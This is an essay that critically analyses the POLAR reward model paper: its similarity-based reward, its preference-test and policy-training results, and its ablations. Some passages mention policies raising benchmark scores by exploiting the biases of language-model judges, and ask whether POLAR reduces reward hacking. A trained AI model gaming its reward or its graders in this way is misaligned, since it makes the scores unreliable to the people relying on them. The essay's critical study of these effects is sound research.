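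POLAR's reward doesn't subtract self-similarity. In principle, a developer could add this subtraction by using POLAR to score each of the policy's answers with the others as references. This would multiply the number of scores to compute, and the proof wouldn't automatically apply. The proof depends on mathematical properties of the similarity measure that POLAR's training doesn't enforce, such as giving the same value when the two texts swap places.

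### Is the reference a ceiling?

In the example, the target gave different answers on different occasions. Dou and colleagues' training set has 1.25 million prompts, each with one fixed reference written by GPT-4o, o1, DeepSeek-R1 or DeepSeek-V3, chosen at random. No single prompt has a 60/40 split to match, so if the score counts exact matches, the best answer is a copy of the reference. POLAR's loss doesn't guarantee that a copy scores highest, but a copy did score highest in both examples that Dou and colleagues print in full.

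For the witty *Dune* summary, a copy of the reference scores 0.47. Another concise and witty summary, which compares the plot to *Game of Thrones*, scores −6.92. A false version of the reference, with the spice and sandworms replaced by magic and dark wizards, scores −7.71. The good alternative therefore scores only 0.8 points above the false version and 7.4 below the copy. A summary wittier than the reference would presumably trail the copy by about as much. So for a given prompt, a response can't outscore the reference by improving on it, and if the reference is wrong, a wrong answer scores highest.

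However, a ceiling on the score for one prompt isn't necessarily a ceiling on the policy. POLAR compares each answer with a reference, but the policy writes its answers from the prompt alone. Training also makes only one pass through the data, so the policy has little opportunity to discover and memorise any particular reference. To raise its score on prompts it hasn't seen, it has to learn what the references have in common, which may include being correct, well organised and about the right length.

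When many similar prompts act in this way as repeated samples of the target, the collapse in the two-answer example can make the policy more accurate than the target. If A is correct, a policy that always answers A is right every time, while one that matched the target's distribution exactly would be right 60% of the time, as the target is. But if B is correct, the policy is always wrong, while the target is right 40% of the time. Rewarding closeness amplifies whatever the target does most often. This helps with arithmetic if the target is usually right, but it does harm in fiction or advice, where the spread of answers may be what is worth learning.

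Only experiments can show whether a skill learned this way carries over to new prompts. Dou and colleagues trained the same policies on the same references, once by copying and once by reinforcement learning with POLAR. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, copying lowered InternLM3-8B's score from 76.0 to 71.0, even though much stronger models had written the references. POLAR raised it from 76.0 to 78.4. Copying would match the target's distribution if the policy had unlimited data and capacity, so the theory of the two-answer example clearly doesn't fully explain these results. Jelassi and colleagues point to one likely reason. A model that learns by copying always continues someone else's correct text during training, but in use it has to continue its own text, including any errors. Reinforcement learning trains the model on text it wrote itself.

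Their own results give better evidence of transfer. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python solutions and tested it on problems in eight other programming languages, for which it had seen no references. Training it to copy the solutions lowered its accuracy from 50.6% to 46.5%, while rewarding feature similarity raised it to 52.4%. On Python problems, the model trained with the similarity reward and the one trained with a reward for passing unit tests both solved 51% in a single sampled attempt, although the similarity reward did not test whether a program worked.

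So a policy can learn things from references that apply well beyond them. Neither paper compares a trained policy with whoever wrote its references, so neither shows that a policy can outperform its source. Dou and colleagues give no benchmark scores for GPT-4o, o1 or the DeepSeek models alongside their own. The case that a policy could outperform its source rests on the argument about amplifying the majority, and on the fact that a policy may start training with abilities its references never display.

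### Several references per prompt

In discussing limitations, Dou and colleagues suggest using several references per prompt, particularly for open-ended tasks, to make the reward less variable. How much this would reduce narrowing depends on how the developer combines the scores.

If the reward is averaged over several references, the best policy is still to always answer A. With three A references and two B references, A scores 0.6 and B scores 0.4, the same as before but without the noise. Averaging does improve on a single fixed reference in one respect, since B now scores 0.4 instead of 0.

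If the reward is the highest score instead, an answer only has to resemble one reference. With five random references per prompt, A matches at least one 99% of the time and B 92%. The reward gap shrinks from 0.20 to 0.07, and with β at 0.1 and a fifty-fifty start, A ends up at 66% instead of 88%. With still more references, the gap nearly disappears and the penalty keeps the policy near fifty-fifty. This preserves variety but doesn't teach the policy the target's proportions, because a policy that always answered A would get just as much reward.

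To recover the proportions, training needs both varied references and the subtraction of self-similarity. If the only reference for a prompt is A and the policy is trained on that prompt repeatedly, the reward is highest when the policy always answers A, even with the subtraction. References for many similar prompts can provide the variety if the policy generalises across them. Otherwise someone has to write more references for each prompt, and Dou and colleagues already list the cost of references as a drawback of POLAR.

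In preliminary trials, POLAR still gave higher scores to correct answers when the reference came from a different prompt that called for similar reasoning. If this holds up, one reference could serve many prompts, and copying it would no longer be the best answer to most of them. The idea hasn't yet been tested systematically or combined with the use of several references.

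## What "close" means after fine-tuning on human rankings

Most pairs of answers are alike in some ways and different in others. One answer may reach the reference's conclusion in entirely different words, while another copies the reference except for a single wrong digit. Which is closer depends on how much weight each kind of similarity gets. POLAR learns this weighting in two stages, first in pretraining on authorship and then in a much shorter round of training on answers that people ranked.

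### Can a measure of similarity be neutral?

Dou and colleagues call the pretraining "criterion-agnostic" because recognising authorship favours neither a criterion, such as brevity, nor its opposite. This is half right. POLAR doesn't have to favour long or short answers, because users can supply a reference of the length they want. But the reference doesn't determine how much length should count compared with, say, accuracy or politeness. Being neutral between long and short answers doesn't resolve this, since preferring either one still means ranking by length. Pretraining also has its own criterion, whether a text shares an author with the reference, and one could reverse that too.

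In *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1970), Nelson Goodman argued that calling two things similar tells us almost nothing unless we specify in what respect. In one of his examples, a bystander at an airport check-in may group bags by shape and colour, but the pilot cares about their weight and the passengers care about who owns them and where they are going. In another, two glasses hold colourless liquid and a third holds red liquid. The colourless pair looks more alike, but one of the two holds water and the other hydrochloric acid, while the red liquid is water with a drop of vegetable dye. Someone who is thirsty would group the two glasses of water together.

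Counting shared properties doesn't help us measure similarity. Any two things share some properties but not all. If every possible way of grouping things counts as a property, every pair shares the same number of properties. Satosi Watanabe derived a result of this kind in 1969 and called it the ugly duckling theorem, because it implies that a duckling is as similar to a swan as two swans are to each other. In *Epistemological Relativity* (1986), Watanabe proved a more general theorem that also covers Goodman's puzzle about the colour of emeralds.

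Three answers to the strawberry question show how it works. A is short and correct, B is long and correct, and C is short and wrong. There are three ways to split them into two groups.

| Property | Answers it groups together | Answer left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Correct or wrong | A and B | C |
| Short or long | A and C | B |
| Both short and correct, or not | B and C | A |

Each pair of answers is grouped together in exactly one row, so by this count all pairs are equally alike. Goodman gives a general formula, by which any two of n things share 2^(n−2) groups. With three answers, each pair shares two groups, the pair itself and the group of all three.

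The last row of the table looks contrived, and most people would drop it. Dropping it is already a choice about which respects count, and it still doesn't determine whether B or C is closer to A. B is closer if correctness counts for three points and length for one, but C is closer if those weights are swapped.

Similarity can still be useful. In 1977 the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed a formula in which similarity rises with the features that two things share and falls with the features that only one of them has, each weighted by how much it stands out in the context. Once the weights are fixed, the comparison is definite. Goodman granted that statements of similarity are "still serviceable in the streets". His argument also offers a possible reason for developers to want a closeness reward. If they could list every respect that mattered, they could score answers on that list and wouldn't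 need a reference. A reference answer is most useful to people who know a good answer when they see one but can't say what makes it good. Since they can't specify the weights, the weights have to come from somewhere else.

During pretraining, POLAR's criteria for similarity come from the pool of policies, so two texts count as similar when they are alike in whatever separates those models. Goodman wrote that the results of laboratory studies of perception "create rather than reflect a measure of sensory similarity", and POLAR's pretraining likewise creates a measure of similarity between texts. The measure doesn't favour long or short answers, but its criteria are unlikely to be anyone's idea of what makes an answer good.

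### Learning from ranked answers

The second stage changes the weights. Dou and colleagues assembled 150,000 prompts with three answers each, and company staff ranked each set of three from best to worst according to preference and how well the answers followed instructions. The best answer then serves as the reference for the other two:

loss = −log sigmoid( r(prompt, best, second) − r(prompt, best, third) ).

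This loss has the same form as the pretraining loss, but the second-ranked answer replaces the text by the reference's author. Suppose the best answer is a long, accurate explanation, the second is a brief, accurate note, and the third is a long explanation with a serious mistake. The third is closer to the best in length and style, but to lower the loss on this example, the model must score the brief note higher. If many rankings are like this, training gives accuracy more weight and length less. Goodman described "is similar to" as "little more than a blank to be filled", and here the staff's rankings determine what counts as similar.

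Dou and colleagues reconcile this with the idea of a policy discriminator by treating the three answers as if they came from different policies, each meeting human standards to a different degree. This uses "policy" more loosely, to mean a level of quality rather than the model that wrote a text, as it does in pretraining.

The loss also doesn't require POLAR to compare the candidates with the reference. The second-ranked answer is the better of the two candidates, so a model that ignored the reference and judged each candidate on its merits could achieve an equally low loss. Fine-tuning may therefore turn POLAR partly into an ordinary judge of quality. The fine-tuned model still uses the reference to some extent, because it reverses its order of two correct strawberry answers when the reference changes.

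Another gap in these examples is that the reference always outranks both candidates. A policy in training may well write answers better than the reference, and POLAR's scores for those answers depend on what it learned from worse ones.

The paper gives two accounts of where the ranked answers came from. According to the main text, a single policy wrote all three answers to a prompt. But according to the appendix, most of the prompts came from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, public datasets that already had two answers per prompt. Dou and colleagues added a third answer from one of the four models that also wrote the references for reinforcement learning. For a smaller number of prompts from real users of chat platforms, they generated all three answers with models from the pretraining pool or with those same four. The appendix is probably more accurate, since it names the datasets and models,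 while the main text describes the procedure in general terms.

If one policy had written all three answers, style would be a poor clue to the ranking, and POLAR would have to learn what the staff valued. Because the answers have different authors, POLAR can use style as a substitute for quality. Stronger models presumably wrote many of the top-ranked answers. If they also wrote many of the second-ranked ones, POLAR could lower its loss by recognising how strong models write, which is close to what pretraining taught it. The paper doesn't report how often each source ranked first, so we can't tell how large this effect is.

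Fine-tuning takes far less computation than pretraining, about one part in 20,000 for the 7-billion-parameter model. It uses each example once, in batches of 320, so it updates the model's parameters fewer than 500 times. Dou and colleagues tried several settings and kept the one that worked best without over-optimising.

It is harder to say that POLAR needs little human labour. Dou and colleagues compare its 150,000 examples with about 15 million for WorldPM and 40 million for Skywork-Reward-8B, two absolute reward models. But WorldPM's pairs came from public forums, not from new rankings by annotators. Dou and colleagues also say elsewhere in the paper that the Skywork models were trained on 80,000 preference pairs, which is fewer than POLAR's 150,000 examples.

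### What the rankings add

Dou and colleagues tested the 1.8-billion-parameter POLAR before and after fine-tuning. Each test question has three ranked answers. The best is the reference, and the model passes if it scores the second above the third, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. They also tested a much simpler measure of closeness, the similarity between each answer's embedding and the reference's, using OpenAI's Text-Embedding-3-Large.

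| Category | POLAR, pretrained only | POLAR, fine-tuned | OpenAI embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 65.7% | 74.2% | 66.1% |
| Language-processing tasks | 70.6% | 68.5% | 62.8% |
| Multilingual | 73.1% | 80.8% | 64.0% |
| Chat | 67.8% | 75.1% | 71.1% |
| Brainstorming | 63.5% | 74.8% | 61.8% |
| Role playing | 60.3% | 70.6% | 70.6% |
| Science and technology | 66.7% | 79.8% | 72.9% |
| Following instructions | 65.4% | 73.1% | 50.0% |
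| Question answering | 70.4% | 80.3% | 57.1% |
| Creative writing | 64.5% | 85.5% | 78.1% |
| Coding | 59.2% | 65.8% | 47.1% |
| Reasoning | 92.3% | 69.2% | 77.8% |
| Average | 66.3% | 74.0% | 65.5% |

Before fine-tuning, POLAR has learned nothing from human rankings, yet it is right about two-thirds of the time. Similar authorship evidently carries some information about quality, at least when the reference is a good answer. Dou and colleagues write that the pretrained model "fails to achieve meaningful performance", which seems too harsh, since InternLM2-Reward-20B, an ordinary reward model, averages only 66.7% in the same test.

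Dou and colleagues also conclude from the comparison with the embedding model that POLAR measures the consistency of two policies, while embeddings pick up only surface similarity. The gap between 74.0% and 65.5% can't show that, because POLAR had trained on 150,000 examples in the same format as the test and the embedding model had not. Without that training, the two differ by 0.8 points. A fair comparison would train the embedding model on the same rankings, which the researchers didn't report doing.

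The two untrained measures have nearly the same average score, but their results differ by task. The embedding does no better than guessing on coding and on following instructions, presumably because a program that works and one that fails can have almost the same meaning. It is well ahead of the pretrained POLAR in creative writing. So the two measures compare texts in different respects, and neither is closer overall to what the test counts as better.

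Much of the test uses labels based on GPT-4's scores, so it measures human preference only indirectly. The main set of questions comes from *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), which used real users' prompts and had GPT-4 score the answers on a five-point scale after listing the features that a good answer to each prompt should have. In a check of 200 pairs, GPT-4 agreed with three annotators' choices 75% of the time on helpfulness and 78% on harmlessness. A person taking the test would probably disagree with a good share of its labels, so 74.0% is a better result than it looks next to 100%. Dou and colleagues added their own human-ranked set, but they don't report its results separately in this comparison.

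Fine-tuning raises the score in ten of the twelve categories. The biggest gain, in creative writing, is too large to be due to luck. The percentages there are consistent with 49 of 76 questions right before fine-tuning and 65 after.

The fall in reasoning, from 92.3% to 69.2%, is larger but is very weak evidence that fine-tuning made POLAR worse. The paper doesn't state how many questions each category has, but 92.3% is 12 out of 13 and 69.2% is 9 out of 13. The ordinary reward models' scores in this category, 53.9% and 46.2%, correspond to 7 and 6 out of 13. The simplest explanation is that there were 13 questions and POLAR got three fewer right after fine-tuning. If three answers changed at random, all three would change in the same direction a quarter of the time.

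No whole number out of 13 gives the embedding's 77.8%, but 7 out of 9 does, so the embedding may have been tested on a different set of questions. Zhou and colleagues have 251 prompts in their reasoning category, so Dou and colleagues either sorted the questions differently or used only a few of them. This evidence doesn't show that human rankings damage POLAR's judgement of reasoning, or that the pretrained model was especially good at it. The category also has little influence on the overall result. The reported averages differ from the plain averages of the twelve rows (68.3%, 74.8% and 65.0%), presumably because larger categories are weighted more heavily.

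### Eight answers about strawberries

The percentages show how often POLAR agrees with a ranking, but not which features of an answer affect its score. The scores that Dou and colleagues print for the fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model give some indication of these features. For the strawberry question, whose reference is one short sentence giving the answer 3, they scored eight answers that vary in form and in the final number.

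| Form of the answer | Final answer 3 | Final answer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Same sentence as the reference | 0.69 | −9.52 |
| Another short sentence | −1.34 | −9.93 |
| Letters listed, 3 r's counted | −6.48 | −9.56 |
| Letters listed, 2 r's counted | −9.29 | −10.94 |

POLAR clearly measures more than how many words two texts share. Changing one digit in the reference sentence lowers the score by 10.2 points, while rewording the sentence but keeping the right number lowers it by only 2.0. Every answer that ends in 3 also scores above every answer that ends in 2, though the narrowest margin is just 0.2.

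That narrow margin comes from the answer that lists the letters, claims to find two r's and then concludes that there are three. A rule that checks only the final number would give it full marks. POLAR also penalizes errors in the working, and scores this answer 2.8 points below the one with the correct count and almost as low as the plain wrong answers.

Format also strongly affects the score. The correctly counted answer scores 5.1 points below the reworded short sentence because the reference happens to be brief.

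This could make a policy less accurate. Suppose a policy is always right when it counts out the letters, but only half the time when it answers in one short sentence. With the scores for the reworded sentence, the short answers earn an average reward of (−1.34 − 9.93) / 2 = −5.6, and the counted answers earn −6.5. Reinforcement learning would push the policy towards the short answers, even though half of them are wrong. Short answers have the higher average reward whenever they are right more than 40% of the time.

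The longer reference on InternLM's release page reverses the incentive, because even a correct short sentence scores below the answer that shows the counting. Whether a policy learns to show its working can therefore depend on whether the reference includes it.

### Six summaries of *Dune*

The other example has no single right answer. The prompt asks for a short, witty one-sentence summary of the first *Dune* novel. The reference is a joke describing the royal teenager's life as a beach without the ocean, but with spice, giant sandworms and deadly politics.

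| Summary | Score |
|---|---|
| Copy of the reference | 0.47 |
| Different joke, comparing the plot to *Game of Thrones* | −6.92 |
| The reference with magic and dark wizards in place of spice and sandworms | −7.71 |
| Witty but too long | −8.43 |
| Accurate and short but not witty | −8.65 |
| Short and witty but drawing on several of the books | −10.36 |

The false version keeps most of the reference's words and all of its rhythm, but it still loses 8.2 points. Dou and colleagues take this as evidence that POLAR weighs several criteria instead of relying on similarity of meaning. A summary with a different joke scores higher, which supports their interpretation.

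The lower scores are less reassuring, because the summary with the invented wizards beats the accurate but dull one by 0.9 points. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap means a 72% chance that an annotator would choose the false summary. An annotator might do so, since the prompt asks for wit and the dull summary has none, or the false summary may still be gaining points from the words it borrowed. Someone who wanted a summary for a library catalogue would certainly rank the accurate one higher, but the score can't be adjusted for who is asking.

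In the strawberry example, a false statement in the reference's own words scores below every correct answer, but in the *Dune* example, one that keeps most of the reference's words scores above a true statement. POLAR may have learned from the rankings that accuracy matters more in a factual question than in a joke, which would be sensible. It is equally possible that POLAR detects a wrong digit more easily than a wizard who doesn't belong in *Dune*.

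Fourteen answers to two hand-picked prompts aren't enough to choose between these explanations, especially since most of the *Dune* summaries differ from the reference in several ways at once. Dou and colleagues attribute the lowest score to that summary's use of later books, but it is also the shortest of the six. To find out how POLAR weighs wording, truth and format, someone would have to vary them one at a time, as the strawberry answers nearly do, on several hundred prompts of different kinds.

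## How well POLAR works as a reward

Dou and colleagues also ran two much larger tests of POLAR. The first checked whether POLAR agreed with rankings of existing answers. The second used POLAR as the reward for training four language models, which were then evaluated on 20 benchmarks. The second test matters more because reward models are meant for training policies, and the results of the two tests don't always agree.

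### Agreement with ranked answers

The preference test gives a reward model the best answer to a question as the reference and checks whether the model ranks the second-best answer above the third. This test was also used to compare POLAR before and after fine-tuning. It has 3,162 questions from RMB and some from real users. Five ordinary reward models were also tested: InternLM2-Reward with 7 and 20 billion parameters, Skywork-Reward with 8 and 27 billion, and WorldPM with 72 billion.

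The paper's abstract highlights two categories. In science and technology, POLAR-7B is right 81.0% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the best ordinary model. In creative writing, the figures are 85.5% and 57.9%. The gains are large, but the categories are small. The percentages are consistent with 84 science questions and 76 creative ones, which would mean POLAR got 22 more right in the first category and 21 more in the second.

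The ordinary models' figures are also slightly too low. InternLM2-Reward-20B gets 60.7% in science and 60.5% in creative writing when its prompt includes the reference, both higher than the reported figures. Dou and colleagues say they report each model's better result, with or without references, but they presumably chose one setting per model by overall average, and this model's average is higher without references.

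Overall, the scores are much closer. POLAR-1.8B averages 74.0%, POLAR-7B averages 76.3%, and Skywork-Reward-27B averages 72.4%. These weighted averages fit the category scores only if roughly 56% of the test questions are about harmlessness. On those questions, Skywork is slightly ahead of POLAR-1.8B, by 75.9% to 74.2%. On all the others combined, POLAR-1.8B gets about 74% right and Skywork about 68%. That is a respectable lead for a model a fifteenth of the size, but POLAR is given the best answer as a reference, while Skywork gets no reference.

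An ablation by Dou and colleagues, which removed parts of POLAR to see what each contributes, shows how much the reference helps. At each model size, they trained two more reward models on POLAR's 150,000 ranked examples, starting from InternLM2.5 models without the authorship pretraining. One took references as input and the other was an ordinary reward model.

| Reward model | 1.8 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
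|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no references | 63.3% | 70.8% |
| References but no pretraining | 72.6% | 76.5% |
| POLAR | 74.0% | 76.3% |

At the larger size, references add 5.7 points and pretraining adds nothing. The headline categories follow nearly the same pattern. In science, the 7-billion-parameter model rises from 54.8% to 77.4% with references, and to 81.0% with pretraining as well. In creative writing, the model without pretraining scores 86.8%, higher than POLAR. Dou and colleagues attribute POLAR's results in this test to its pretraining, but in their own ablation most of the improvement comes from the reference.

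### Why leaderboards can't rank POLAR

Published leaderboards can't settle the comparison because their test format doesn't include a reference, which POLAR needs to score an answer. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), for example, compares reward models on five public benchmarks, including RMB. In a typical question from such a benchmark, the reward model scores competing answers to a prompt and passes if it scores the right one highest.

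To test POLAR on a reward model benchmark, someone would have to supply a reference for every question, and the choice of reference would change the test. If a question has only two answers and the better one becomes the reference, only the worse one is left to score, so Dou and colleagues needed three ranked answers per question. A strong language model could write the references instead, but POLAR's result would then depend partly on that model. The model's correct answers would work almost like an answer key, and its mistakes would count against POLAR. POLAR's 76.3% therefore isn't directly comparable with other models' published RMB scores.

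### Training four policies

For the training test, Dou and colleagues used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Each policy trained once on 1.25 million prompts, in about 1,200 batches of 1,024. A run took two days on 32 H800 GPUs, except for the largest policy, which took three days on 64. The table shows the average score on the 20 benchmarks before training and after training with three of the reward models. WorldPM was the best of the five ordinary reward models for every policy.

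| Policy | Before | WorldPM-72B | POLAR-1.8B | POLAR-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3-8B | 56.49 | 60.49 | 62.60 | 63.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.36 | 49.64 | 52.71 | 56.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.95 | 58.83 | 60.35 | 60.90 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64.49 | 67.15 | 68.55 | 70.47 |

POLAR-7B beats WorldPM by 2.1 to 6.7 points with a tenth of WorldPM's parameters. Training with POLAR-7B lowered the score in 5 of the 80 combinations of policy and benchmark, while training with WorldPM lowered it in 19. Some of the other reward models caused large drops. For example, InternLM2-Reward-7B cut Llama's score on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, from 71.3 to 54.3. POLAR-7B's only large drop was on MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, where Llama's score fell from 60.7 to 50.7.

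The averages need to be interpreted carefully because they are plain means of scores on different scales. MT-Bench is scored out of 10 and barely affects the average, while AlpacaEval is scored out of 100 and can affect it much more. Llama's AlpacaEval score rose from 23.7 to 72.3 with POLAR-7B, which accounts for 2.4 points of its 9.0-point average gain. AlpacaEval and two similar benchmarks of open-ended requests, Arena-Hard and WildBench, together account for between 47% and 62% of POLAR-7B's average gain, depending on the policy.

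All three rely on a language model to judge the answers. So do MT-Bench, AlignBench and, at least in part, the two instruction-following benchmarks. Language-model judges have biases, and a policy can raise its score by exploiting them. The other 13 benchmarks compare the policy's answer with a stored one or run the code it wrote. On those 13, POLAR-7B raised the four policies' averages by 2.7 to 4.6 points, and WorldPM raised them by at most 1.7. POLAR still leads WorldPM by 2.3 to 3.4 points on these benchmarks, so the judges' biases can't explain that lead. However, the improvement from training with POLAR looks considerably smaller without the judged benchmarks.

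Dou and colleagues averaged their results over several random seeds but don't report how much the runs varied. Differences of half a point, such as the one between the two POLAR sizes for InternLM3-8B, could easily be due to chance, but a lead across all four policies is unlikely to be.

### When the two tests disagree

According to Dou and colleagues, the two POLAR sizes perform similarly in the preference test, with a gap of 2.3 points, but the larger one is much better for training. Its training advantage is clear for Llama, at 3.6 points, but smaller for Qwen2.5-32B, at 1.9, and only about 0.6 for the other two policies.

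The ablation gives better evidence that the preference test doesn't fully measure how well a model works as a reward. The 7-billion-parameter model with references but no pretraining scored 76.5% on the preference test, about the same as POLAR-7B's 76.3%. But when used as the reward for InternLM3-8B, it led to an average score of 60.76, compared with 63.18 for POLAR.

Zhou and colleagues, six of whom also worked on POLAR, report that RMB scores correlate positively with how well reward models do in alignment tasks. Both findings can be true, because a correlation across many reward models doesn't guarantee the order of any two. A plausible reason for the difference is that the preference test only requires picking the better of two finished answers, while reinforcement learning uses the size of the score gaps and keeps producing new answers that the reward model wasn't trained on.

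*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found a similar mismatch with language models as judges. In one experiment, the judge that was most accurate on fixed answers did not train the best policy. In another, the ranking depended on when training stopped. The policies were rated with Elo scores, as in chess. One that learned from a judge trained for the job peaked at 803 but fell to 501 by step 460. By then, a policy that learned from a judge without that training was at 542.

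Dou and colleagues report one end point for each run, so their results don't show whether POLAR's advantage would last through longer training. For the same reason, the results don't support the claim on InternLM's release page that POLAR significantly reduces reward hacking. That would require training until the reward and an independent measure of quality diverge, and showing that this happens later with POLAR, which the paper doesn't do.

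### Where the gain comes from

Dou and colleagues also used their ablation models to train InternLM3-8B, so POLAR's gain can be split into three steps: using an ordinary reward model trained on POLAR's ranked answers, adding references, and adding the authorship pretraining. The table shows the gain from each step on all 20 benchmarks and on the 13 that need no language-model judge.

| Step | 7B, all 20 | 7B, the 13 | 1.8B, all 20 | 1.8B, the 13 |
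|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward training | +3.24 | +1.43 | +1.11 | +0.18 |
| Adding references | +1.03 | +1.56 | +1.85 | +1.12 |
| Adding pretraining | +2.42 | +0.57 | +3.15 | +1.39 |
| Total | +6.69 | +3.56 | +6.11 | +2.69 |

Across all 20 benchmarks, pretraining accounts for about a third of the gain at the larger size and half at the smaller. So pretraining does seem to help when the model is used as a reward in training, even though it adds little in the preference test. It also makes up for POLAR-1.8B's smaller size, since that model beats the 7-billion-parameter model that lacks it, by 62.60 to 60.76.

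On the 13 benchmarks without a judge, however, pretraining the 7-billion-parameter reward model adds just 0.57 points, which may be noise, while references add nearly three times as much. Most of the benefit of pretraining at this size appears when a language model does the grading. This might be good news for POLAR, because developers most need a reward model for open-ended requests, and code or a stored answer can handle much of the rest. But pretraining on authorship might also have made POLAR better at rewarding the style of the references, which came from models stronger than the policies, and the judges may favor that style. A blind human comparison of the trained policies' answers could help decide between these explanations, but Dou and colleagues don't report one.

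The ablation also doesn't show why pretraining helps. POLAR-7B trained on 3.6 trillion more tokens than the models it is compared with. Its advantage might come from the authorship task, or just from the extra training on pairs of long texts. A stricter test would give another model the same amount of extra training on a different task, such as WorldPM's task of predicting votes on public forums. This would take a lot of compute at the larger size, but a smaller model could give a first indication.

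The ordinary 7-billion-parameter reward model in the first row of the table brings InternLM3-8B to 59.73, which is better than four of the five ready-made models from other laboratories, including Skywork-Reward-27B at 58.34. It uses no references and had no special pretraining. Its main advantage is probably its training data, since its prompts came from the same sources as those for reinforcement learning, and many of its ranked answers came from the models that wrote the references. Part of POLAR's lead over Skywork and the other ready-made models therefore comes from training data that suited the test.

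### Copying the same references

The MATH-500 comparison between copying and POLAR was part of a larger experiment in which Dou and colleagues trained three of the policies to copy the references.

| Policy | Before | Copying | POLAR-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3-8B | 56.49 | 56.44 | 63.18 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.95 | 54.66 | 60.90 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64.49 | 65.82 | 70.47 |

Copying barely changed the average scores of the two smaller policies, but their scores on individual benchmarks changed a lot. InternLM3-8B lost more than 9 points on each of two reasoning benchmarks, BBH and KOR-Bench, but gained 4.3 on DROP, which tests reading comprehension. Copying did better than POLAR for all three policies on DROP and on HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

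On AlpacaEval, copying raised Qwen2.5-32B's score from 37.3 to 75.5, close to the 78.9 it reached with POLAR, but the same copying-trained policy got worse at programming and competition mathematics. A policy can apparently do well on AlpacaEval by learning to write like a stronger model. On WildBench, another judged benchmark, copying cut InternLM3-8B's score from 13.7 to 5.8 and Qwen2.5-7B's from 24.3 to 2.8, while POLAR raised both to about 40.

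Dou and colleagues conclude that the gains come from POLAR and not just from the references. The table supports this, but it doesn't show that the closeness reward makes the difference. InternLM3-8B reached 59.73 when trained with the ordinary reward model from the ablation, which never reads a reference. So reinforcement learning with an ordinary reward model trained on these rankings closes about half of the 6.7-point gap between copying and POLAR.

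The copying runs may also have been weaker than they needed to be. All three policies had already had extensive instruction training, and copying can undo some of that if the learning rate is too high or the training too long. The paper gives detailed settings for reinforcement learning but none for copying, so it is hard to tell whether Dou and colleagues looked for good copying settings.

### The missing rivals

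Outside the ablation, POLAR was the only reward model that had learned to use references. Dou and colleagues also gave references to the ordinary models, using a prompt that presents the reference as the "desired output" and requests "your own unique response". The reward model then scores the policy's answer as a reply to that request. Ordinary reward models aren't trained for this, and the prompt is arguably a request for an answer that differs from the reference. The ordinary models did consistently worse as training rewards with this prompt, so the published training results all come from runs without it.

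A fairer comparison would be with a language model that reads the reference and then grades the answer. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), published in the same month as POLAR, used such a grader as a baseline. It scored each answer from 1 to 10, and the score became the reward for a Qwen2.5-7B policy. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that references from frontier models made weaker judges substantially more accurate, and that human-written references could improve strong judges too. They then used these judges for training.

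A language-model judge can be a strong competitor even without a reference. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) trained a Qwen3-8B policy on grades from another Qwen3-8B that was only prompted to grade. The policy scored 32.7 on the hard prompts of Arena-Hard 2.0, compared with 26.4 when it was trained with a recent Skywork reward model of the same size. None of these works tested POLAR, and Dou and colleagues tested no judge of this kind, so nobody knows which would do better. A judge that writes out its reasoning would use more compute per answer than POLAR, which produces a score in one pass. The difference adds up over 1.25 million answers, but POLAR's pretraining also takes a great deal of compute.

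An answer verifier would be another natural baseline for questions with a definite answer, since a developer could simply reward correct results. POLAR's gains on the two mathematics benchmarks were modest, at 0.7 to 5 points on each.

The ordinary reward models that Dou and colleagues tested are no longer the best of their kind either. They didn't test the newer Skywork-Reward-V2. In the comparison in *Diffusion Reward Models*, an 8-billion-parameter version of V2 averages 76.9, against 67.8 for a 70-billion-parameter model from Nvidia. Dou and colleagues' paper gives conflicting figures for the amount of Skywork's training data, which may result from a mix-up with V2.

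### Newer policies and outside tests

The four policies date from 2024 and January 2025, and are far weaker than the models of late 2026. POLAR's pretraining pool also includes three of them and checkpoints of the fourth's base model. The training test therefore provides little evidence of how well POLAR works with a policy whose writing it wasn't trained on.

InternLM's release page has results for a model that was not in the pool, Qwen3-8B, which reasons at length before it answers. Training with POLAR on a public dataset of answers from DeepSeek-R1 improved all 18 scores that the page lists. As in the earlier results, scores rose more on Arena-Hard (from 83.2 to 89.5) and WildBench (from 58.4 to 72.1), which use a judge, than on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition (from 67.5 to 68.7). The largest gain on a benchmark without a judge was on MBPP, a set of simple programming problems, from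 83.7 to 93.0. These results are useful evidence that POLAR works outside its pool. But the page has no run that used another reward model or trained the model to copy the answers, so it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement depended on POLAR.

All of these results come from POLAR's developers. Reviewers examined the experiments before NeurIPS published the paper by Dou and colleagues in its main conference track, but they don't normally repeat training runs that use 32 GPUs for two days. As of December 2026, nobody outside the group appears to have published a replication or an independent test. The 1.8-billion-parameter version is small enough for a university laboratory to test.

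An independent test of POLAR like the one in *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) would be especially informative. *Reward Auditor* changed the form of prompts and answers while trying to keep the meaning, and measured whether this lowered 26 reward models' confidence in the better answer. On chat questions, translating the answers significantly lowered the confidence of 22 models, and replacing words with synonyms did so for 20. Skywork-Reward-27B was one of the few that withstood every change.

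Zang and colleagues then trained policies with ten of the models, with and without the same kinds of disturbance. Reward models that had done worse in the audit tended to produce policies that suffered more from the disturbance, with a rank correlation of −0.88. POLAR wasn't among the 26, and the audit would need references to include it, because it gives reward models only a prompt and an answer. The tester could then change the form of the reference as well as the answer. POLAR might well do badly, since just showing the letter count lowered the score of a correct strawberry answer by five points.

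## Other fixed ways to score an answer against a reference

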